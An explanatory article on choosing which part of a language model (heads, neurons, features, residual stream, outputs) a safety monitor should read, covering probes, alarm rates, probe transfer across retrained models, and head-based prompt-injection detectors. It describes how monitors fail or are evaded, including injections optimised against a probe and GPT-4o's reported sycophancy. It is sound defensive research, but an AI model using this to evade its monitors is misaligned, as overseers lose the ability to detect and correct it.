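# Choosing the level of description at which to monitor a neural network

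## The parts of a language model that a monitor can read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chat assistants and software agents work this way. The companies that run them train them to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is not yet robust enough to rely on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding monitors. A monitor is a procedure that scores a model's input, internal state or output and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator decides what happens next, such as blocking the reply or passing the request to a slower but better checker.

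A monitor can compute its score from a single attention head, a single neuron, a learned feature, the whole residual stream, or only what the model writes and does. The kind of unit it reads is its level of description. The level affects how well the monitor detects its target and whether it still works after the developer retrains or replaces the model. Following one sentence through the network helps show what these units are.

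### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ask why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have".

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The network has dozens of layers, and each one adds something to the stream. If hₗ is the stream as it enters layer l, then

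hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention(hₗ) + MLP(hₗ + attention(hₗ))

In each layer, the attention heads first read the stream and add to it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then reads the result and adds its own output. Leaving aside some rescaling between steps, this is the standard order described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), though in some models the two parts run in parallel. Because every step is an addition, the stream at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs in earlier layers have added. A monitor there can pick up information from any of them, but the sum does not show which component supplied it.

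Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The network needs them in the example because it has to predict a verb at "Impressionists", a plural noun, while the subject, "report", is singular and three words back. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position up to it. It multiplies the query with each key and turns the results into weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms it and adds it to the stream. A head with most of its weight on "report" could move the information that the subject is singular to "Impressionists". A monitor can record the attention pattern, which has about half a million weights per head for a text of 1,000 tokens, and the vector that the head adds to the stream.

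The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each (the original transformer used one that sets negative values to zero). Each resulting number is the value of one neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, which the block multiplies by the neuron's value and adds to the stream. So one can think of a neuron as detecting a pattern and adding its vector to the stream when the pattern appears, and a monitor can record one number per neuron per token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their MLPs, so a given neuron may not run on a given token.

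After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into one raw score for each vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A monitor outside the network sees the resulting text and sometimes the probabilities. Existing monitors of agents also use actions, tool calls and written reasoning, according to *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting an agent's misconduct before it happens.

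### Why researchers look for directions

Individual neurons are hard to monitor because a neuron often stands for more than one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another.

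*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Let red be (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm for blue, and colours are either fully on or off. The first neuron alone can't distinguish blue from green, because its value is −0.5 for both. The second neuron is −0.87 for blue, but it is 0 when blue and green are on together, which is also its value for red. The monitor can instead combine both neurons in the sum −0.5 × (first neuron) − 0.87 × (second neuron), which measures how far the activation points in blue's direction. The sum is 1 for blue alone, 0.5 for blue with one other colour, and −0.5 or less for red, green or the two together, so any threshold between 0 and 0.5 separates the cases with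 blue from those without it.

This encoding fails if all three colours are on, because the arrows cancel and white looks the same as nothing. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means few features are active at once. Text is often sparse in this sense. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a passage about the Eiffel Tower, which is unlikely to need features for quantum physics. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, a simple readout recovers a random set of active features with high probability, as long as the expected number active is at most on the order of d/log n.

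Superposition is less well established in large language models than in toy networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites toy networks, built by Elhage and colleagues, that definitely show it. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This uncertainty probably matters little to a monitor's designer, because a weighted combination of many neurons may separate what one neuron mixes up, whatever causes the mixing. A single neuron is itself a direction, with all the weight on one coordinate, so a search over directions includes individual neurons.

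The case for reading directions rather than individual coordinates is even stronger in the residual stream. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons some chance of meaning something. No operation singles out the residual stream's coordinates like this. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the computation unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any particular coordinate to stand for anything.

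Researchers find useful directions with or without labelled examples. The linear probe is the simplest method that uses labels. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known method that doesn't, learn a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations.

### A linear probe

An activation is any of the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. A linear probe computes

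score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Take a stream with only three numbers and a probe with w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and b = −0.2. For a request with h = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. For another with h = (0.5, 1, 1), it is 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.5. With the threshold at 0, the first request raises an alarm and the second does not.

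Training the probe means choosing w and b so that the scores fit labelled examples, such as requests that people have marked harmful or harmless. A request has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores. The basic probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the scores of all tokens at one layer near the middle of the network.

Probes are popular largely because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only the multiplication by w. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), gives a figure of about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. That is several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier needs. The main alternative is to have a second language model judge each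 request, which can double the computation needed to serve it if the second model is comparably capable. Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something that was only correlated with the property in the training examples. This second problem matters more when the probe is used as an alarm.

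### Hit rates, false alarms and AUROC

Once a monitor has a threshold, two numbers describe its performance. These are the hit rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either.

Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

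Neither the AUROC nor the two rates take account of how rare harmful cases are. An operator has to. Imagine a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 80% of those. That makes 800 real alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 999,000 harmless requests produce 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of all alarms are real. At 0.1% there are 999 false alarms, and the real share rises to about 44%. In general, if p is the share of harmful cases,

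share of alarms that are real = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied this formula to monitors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data and assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks. Under those conditions, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. If one session in a thousand were an attack, the same formula would give 0.4%. Benchmark results tend to obscure this problem because benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

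The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor catches only the harmful cases that score higher than 99.9% of the harmless ones, and the AUROC gives almost no weight to that region. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an agent exposed to planted instructions. The probe ranked the agent's individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. That sample is small, slightly under the minimum Gao had planned for. The gap was milder in a larger test on high-stakes requests, where a monitor combining a probe with a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at the same setting. In an exploratory run, Gao trained a probe for the low-false-alarm region. Its AUROC fell from 0.934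 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm budget it caught more cases with fewer false alarms than before.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks an agent at ten steps of a harmless task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. An operator who wants 95% confidence that false alarms stay under 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases by Gao's formula, and roughly 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

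So a high AUROC alone does not make a monitor usable. The hit rate at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate is more informative, and some work now reports it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, sets its probes' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) instead sets each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, then compares the hit rates. Even a carefully set threshold can become outdated when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that an update can shift a monitor's false-alarm rate while barely changing its AUROC.

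### The five levels

Heads and neurons are parts of the network as built, so a monitor can read them directly. Reading other directions requires an extra component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) weigh this requirement against the often clearer meaning of those directions. The last column of the table covers the labels needed to build the monitor. Measuring the monitor's hit rate requires labelled harmful cases, whichever level it reads.

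| Level | What the monitor reads | Access | Labels to build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The head's attention pattern, or the vector it writes | Model internals | Yes, to choose the head |
| Neuron | One number per token | Model internals | Yes, to choose the neuron |
| Learned feature | The strength of one learned direction | Model internals, plus a trained sparse autoencoder or similar | Not to learn the features; usually to choose which ones to watch |
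| Residual stream | The full vector at one or more layers | Model internals | Yes for a probe; an anomaly detector needs only normal traffic |
| Outputs | Text, tool calls and other actions | What the model returns | Not if a second language model judges them; yes for a trained classifier |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies is limited to the last row.

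## What it means to choose a level, and for a finding to hold across models

The idea of describing one system at several levels comes from the study of the brain. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three kinds of description, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a cash register. The computational description covers what the register does, which is addition. The algorithmic description covers its number format and the steps it follows, such as adding the rightmost decimal digits first and carrying. The implementational description covers the gears or silicon that carry out those steps. A mechanical register and a phone can run the same algorithm without sharing any parts.

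Of the five levels that a monitor can read, heads, neurons, features and the residual stream are mostly different ways of dividing up the implementation, while outputs are evidence about what the model computes. The five therefore don't correspond to Marr's levels, but his scheme is still useful to a monitor's designer because it puts the computational question first. For deception, He and colleagues would start by asking what counts as lying for an AI system and when a model does it. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which heads or layers are involved. In their view, interpretability researchers have concentrated on the implementation and neglected the computational question. A monitor's designer has to answer that question, because labeling examples of deception and measuring a hit rate both require deciding what deception is.

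Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that researchers usually pick their unit "arbitrarily", for instance because earlier studies used it, and cite the early focus on single neurons as an example. They recommend choosing the unit by how well it matches a proposed operation. For example, neuroscientists had long believed that the brain must cut speech into segments, and they made progress on explaining how by studying the rhythms of groups of neurons and ignoring the wiring.

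Mueller and colleagues judge a unit by the goal it serves. They suggest learned directions for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, and heads, neurons or whole layers for only finding where something happens. A monitor only has to detect one property at a tolerable false-alarm rate and keep doing so after the model changes. A direction that just correlates with the property may be enough for detection, but continuing to detect it after the model changes is harder. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers may have to search for directions again after substantial fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), though they also cite a study by Prakash and colleagues in which the same components tracked entities before and after fine-tuning.

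### Whole representations or their parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes. Much of this work is bottom-up, meaning that researchers start from neurons, attention heads and circuits (small groups of components that together do a task) and build towards an account of behaviour. In top-down work, they start from a human-defined concept and look for it in the network. A probe for harmful requests is top-down because researchers choose the labels before they look inside the network.

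In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for working top-down, with patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. They first argue that a large network has an enormous number of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists usually study such complex systems at a higher level than their individual parts. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

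Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that a mechanism need not be small. Biologists give mechanistic explanations of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is uniquely mechanistic. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. Both replies defend the search for mechanisms, but neither gives a reason to prefer neurons to larger units. Williams and colleagues hold that there is no single correct way to divide up a network. The two sides are therefore closer on the choice of unit than the commentary's title suggests.

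Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model would probably have been enough. Short explanations also leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are. They regard it as a mere assumption that AI reasoning follows processes a human could grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract.

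This premise matters less for monitoring than for explanation, because a monitor only has to detect one property. The worry about rare cases also applies to monitoring, but it applies just as much to a probe on the whole residual stream, because that probe learns from a limited set of examples.

Some findings about a model's internals have failed to hold when the data or the task's format changed. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, identified components involved in one task, but they performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

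Defenders point to successes elsewhere. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites many interpretable mechanisms found in large models. Potts lists practical gains, such as better designs for state-space models (an alternative to transformers) from research on attention heads. But Potts concedes the point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and no publicly known analysis of its internals had given a warning.

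Their last premise is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which they take to show that organisation matters more than individual parts. This inference seems too quick, because a removed layer may have had a definite job that other layers could take over. Mueller and colleagues describe this kind of compensation among attention heads. Such compensation is a reason to be wary of an alarm that relies on one head, but it doesn't show that heads have no identifiable function.

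Neuroscience had the same dispute earlier. He et al. note that a complete map of a tiny worm's neurons and connections was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. Vilas et al. think both camps overpromised, and they recommend combining top-down and bottom-up approaches, partly because bottom-up researchers also make assumptions when they choose what to measure. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also complain that piecemeal explanations don't show how a system works as a whole, and they conclude that researchers should do more mechanistic work.

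Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work "at the level of most invariances", meaning the level where the most general rules hold. This is good advice for monitors, but it leaves open which level that is and what has to stay the same.

### Four claims about two models

Suppose a researcher finds that head 5 in layer 3 of model A responds to malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and builds an alarm that monitors that head. The developer then trains model B. Saying that the finding "holds" for B could mean any of four things.

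| Claim | What it means here | What the operator has to do for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | Head 5 in layer 3 of B responds too | Check the threshold |
| Same job | Some head in B responds | Find that head |
| Replication | The same method, refitted with labels on B, gives a working alarm | Run labelled examples through B and refit |
| Transfer | The rule fitted on A works on B without new labels | At most, match the two models' activations on unlabelled text, then check the threshold |

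People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. If the same head performs a function in both models, then some head performs it in each, but knowing that some head performs it in each doesn't show that it is the same head. Replication doesn't require a shared mechanism. If most of the harmful examples mention weapons and the harmless ones don't, a probe refitted on each model can succeed by detecting the topic, and the two probes may use quite different information to do it. Transfer is more demanding than replication in practice, because refitting could normally also have found a rule that works on B without new labels.

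The work needed to replicate a finding on a new model depends on what the labels describe. Whether a request is harmful is an input property, fixed by the text alone, so the operator can keep the old labels and only has to run the old examples through the new model. Whether a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion is a model behaviour. Model B may disagree where model A agreed, so someone has to observe B and label the examples again.

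Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks a related question about components: when do two models have the "same" circuit? Trott proposes five axes on which they could correspond:

- functional: the components do the same thing;
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training;
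- relational: they interact with other components in the same way, for example by always following a certain kind of head;
- configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats functional agreement, the "same job" claim in the table, as the minimum. Positional agreement is a weaker claim than "same place", because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary and Trott expects at most the depth to match. A probe's frozen direction would need something like configurational agreement to work in another model. Developmental agreement could help a researcher decide when to look during training, but not where to look in the finished model. In Trott's test on small models, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at consistent times, but their positions were much less consistent. Replication and transfer have no axis because they apply to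 a method or a rule, not a component.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools could soon rediscover the relevant circuits in every new model, so that nobody would need findings to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how models resemble each other and differ. That is a good answer for a scientist, but an operator may find the objection more persuasive, at least for input properties, because refitting a probe at every release could take little effort. The objection is less persuasive where labels are scarce, as they are for rare kinds of misconduct. Trott also quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who say that if circuits mostly failed to recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

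### Same behaviour, different coordinates

Good behaviour in the new model does not guarantee that an old monitor still works. Suppose we swap neuron 5 in one MLP block of a trained model with another neuron in the same block, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Every output stays the same, but a monitor that reads neuron 5 now gets the other neuron's values.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out the algebra. The block computes

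MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and φ is the nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Reordering before φ has the same effect as reordering after it, so

W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = MLP(x)

because PᵀP cancels out. Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings. The heads in a layer can change places too, since the layer just adds up their outputs. A head can even become two heads with the same attention pattern that each contribute half of the original output, so behaviour doesn't fix how many heads share a job.

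The residual stream can be rotated continuously without changing the network's output. Suppose we use a rotation R to replace every stream vector h with Rh. To compensate, we replace each matrix W that reads the stream with WRᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to it with RW. A reading matrix then produces (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh, exactly as before. *ARO* (2026) explains that this works across the whole network with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step. RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length, which rotation doesn't change. Theus and colleagues show that models with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten to fit the same scheme.

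A two-dimensional example shows how rotating the stream affects a probe. Suppose the probe is w = (1, 0) with its threshold at 0. A harmful request has h = (2, 1) and scores 2, while a harmless one has h = (−1, −3) and scores −1. Rotating the stream by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the harmful request becomes (−1, 2) and the harmless one (3, −1). The old probe now scores them −1 and 3, so it misses the harmful request and flags the harmless one, though the model's replies haven't changed. Rotating the probe as well, to (0, 1), restores the original scores, and refitting it on labelled examples would also work. The finding therefore replicates in the rotated model, even though the original probe direction fails there if used unchanged.

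The rotation preserves relations between inputs. The distance between the two requests is 5 before and after the rotation, and their dot product is −5 both times. A monitor that compares each new request with a stored set of known harmful ones would therefore give the same scores, provided the operator first runs the stored texts through the new model.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a more general version of this argument, by Barbiero and colleagues. If two internal descriptions are related by a symmetry, meaning that each can be transformed into the other and both produce the same behaviour, any difference between the explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The paper objects that this doesn't make clear how violating such a symmetry causes a method to fail in practice. For a monitor, the failure is easy to specify,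 as the example shows.

The guarantee about distances depends on the change being a rotation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical output scores. If the two models' final-layer states have the same number of dimensions, and both the states and the output matrices make full use of those dimensions, then an invertible linear map plus a shift, g, turns one model's states into the other's. For a probe f to work the same way on the second model, it has to become f∘g⁻¹, which undoes g and then applies f. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) finds that stretching can substantially change which inputs look similar while the predictions stay the same. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out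 that LayerNorm, biases and the nonlinear functions in a real transformer rule out arbitrary changes of this kind. Lee and Kondor's result also covers only the final layer, and many probes read middle layers.

Real retraining may not scramble the coordinates. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so much of the old coordinate system probably survives it. There is no such reason to expect it to survive training from a new random start. Theus and colleagues took independently trained GPT-2 models, reordered and rotated one to match the other, and then mixed their weights. The mixtures performed nearly as well as the originals, which suggests that the models differed largely in their coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and proposes that transformers of the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence comes from small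 models, the largest with about 70 million parameters, and even in these the activations matched after rotation but the weights that produced them did not.

### Modular addition as a test case

Whether two networks share a mechanism can also depend on how abstractly we describe it. The best-studied example is modular addition, where a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 gives 2.

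Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved the task by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles, a circuit others called the clock. Zhong and colleagues then found networks that averaged the two points on the circle instead, a circuit they named the pizza. Changing the training settings could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks contained both. Simple MLPs seemed to differ from both, because they used about n/2 frequencies (the number of times a pattern repeats around the circle), while the transformers used a handful. By then the idea that networks converge on one solution looked untenable, even for a task this simple.

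McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14, because several numbers fit each remainder but only 14 fits both.

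The networks do something similar with waves. In a simplified model of the output, candidate answer k gets the score

h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n)

for m frequencies f₁ to fₘ. At the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the score is m. At a wrong answer the waves disagree and partly cancel. With n = 12 and only frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.87. Adding frequency 5 raises the correct score to 2, while the best wrong answer gets 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of n.

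The experiments used MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. After the inputs were renumbered to remove differences in frequency, first-layer neurons from MLPs and from the networks called clocks and pizzas had the same wave shape. In the MLPs, replacing every neuron with a fitted wave kept test accuracy at 100%. The match is less clean in later layers of the transformers, which needed a more complicated formula. The extension to other kinds of group arithmetic is partly a conjecture.

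This result is encouraging for a theory of what networks learn, but it is less useful for monitoring. Networks that share the algorithm can use different frequencies, so a neuron with frequency 3 in one network may have no counterpart in the next. The "same job" claim holds only if the job is defined as loosely as "narrows down the possible answers". An alarm needs a particular quantity and a threshold, which the abstract description leaves out. To monitor a new network, somebody would first have to find its frequencies.

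Language models can differ even in the algorithm they use. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without needing to name it. They create variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, so each variant should still use the original model's algorithm. They then check whether one model's internal states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means the test can't distinguish the models. They hand-coded small transformers to check whether a list is a permutation. Four sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with two counting methods.

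They also tested models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies that had traced different circuits by hand. Pythia may therefore lack the intermediate step that a monitor reads in GPT-2, even when both models answer "Mary".

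## Single attention heads and neurons

An alarm that reads a single head or neuron may fail if the developer retrains the model from a new random start, because a different head or neuron may play the same role in the new model, or none may. Researchers can measure how often this happens by training the model many times from different random starts.

### Training the same model fifty times

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small GPT-2-style models using 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs differed in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the heads per layer (8 or 16), the training algorithm, and whether the model had MLP blocks, and they trained each of these 50 times. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they trained five times each. Runs of the same design differed only in the random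 seed.

They compared heads by their attention patterns. A pattern consists of weights between the tokens of a prompt, and the tokens are the same in every model, so the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream don't get in the way. They wrote out each pattern as one long list of numbers and took the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Averaging over 100 prompts gave a similarity s(i, j) between head i in one run and head j in another. The stability of head i in run m is

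S(i) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (over the other runs n) maxⱼ s(i, j)

where N is the number of runs and j goes through the heads in the same layer of run n. In other words, they found the best match for head i in each other run and averaged the scores of these matches. Suppose there are two other runs with two heads per layer. If head i scores 0.9 and 0.4 in one and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, its stability is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

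In one model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Other designs had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were in the same layer, although heads from the middle layers more often matched heads in a neighbouring layer.

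A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. The first token can only attend to itself, so all patterns begin with the same weight of 1. Two heads that each put all their weight on a different token at every later position would still score 0.5 on a two-token prompt and 0.2 on a five-token prompt. Generic heads also have an advantage, because several heads may share the same best match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while those in middle layers are more distinctive. Part of the dip in stability may therefore come from specialisation. The dip still matters for monitoring, because a monitor's designer is probably looking for a specialised head.

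Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. The shared first weight probably contributes too, since it counts for less as the prompt gets longer. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, far beyond this range.

The training algorithm also affected stability. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, though the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 across the designs with at least four layers. Bali and colleagues therefore tried weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Switching from the Adam algorithm to AdamW, which adds weight decay, clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. The models predicted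 text about as well as with Adam. Developers of large models commonly use weight decay, so the AdamW results are probably more relevant.

Bali and colleagues also tested how much unstable heads matter by switching off one head at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. They conclude that unstable heads are more important in later layers than in earlier ones, but the evidence is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

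They found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, whichever algorithm they used. However, they scored the stream with a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. CKA measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. It ignores rotations, so a high score suggests that a probe can be refitted to the other model but doesn't show that the old probe will work unchanged.

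The largest model in the study had 124 million parameters, while several of the monitoring studies below used 8-billion-parameter models, which are more than 60 times larger. The dip might deepen in larger networks, as it did between 2 and 12 layers, or more training might make the runs more alike. Trott tested heads that attend to the preceding token in four Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, with nine runs of each. Even these simple heads weren't always in the same layer. In the smallest model, they ended up in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

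### Monitors that search for their heads

Recent head-based monitors get around this instability by choosing their heads anew in each model. One of them reads attention patterns to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model should only process, such as a web page it has to summarise. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, take each head's attention from the last token of the prompt and compute

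ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

where the instructions come from the application's developer and the data is the untrusted material. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the instructions, 0.2 on the data and the rest on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. If a hidden command in the data draws 0.4 away from the instructions, ρ falls to 0.25.

Qin and colleagues then fit a linear probe to the ratios of all heads, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and select the heads whose weights remain non-zero. They fit one probe to detect whether an injection is present (an input property) and another to predict whether the model will obey it (a model behaviour). On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe kept about 10 heads per task and the obedience probe kept 100 to 300, and the two sets were largely different.

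The presence probe and Attention Tracker, an earlier detector that also uses attention, both detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Predicting whether a model would obey an injection was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.953 across the models and four tasks. The presence score predicted obedience poorly, with an AUROC of 0.707.

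Predicting obedience can prevent many unnecessary refusals. In a sentiment classification test with the most basic instructions, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections on its own. A monitor that blocks every injection would refuse all 322. Using both probes, Qin and colleagues refused 12.4% of them and missed successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. The monitor did worse against an attacker who could see its scores. When they optimised 50 injections to evade the obedience probe, 24% both got through and succeeded.

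Other monitors read a head's vector instead of its attention pattern. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) trains a separate linear probe on each head's vector at the last token of the prompt, using labelled harmful and harmless requests. It ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation examples, keeps the best 16 and averages the probabilities from those probes. In Llama 3.1 8B a head's vector has 128 numbers, so the method reads 2,048 numbers in total and isn't really a single-component monitor.

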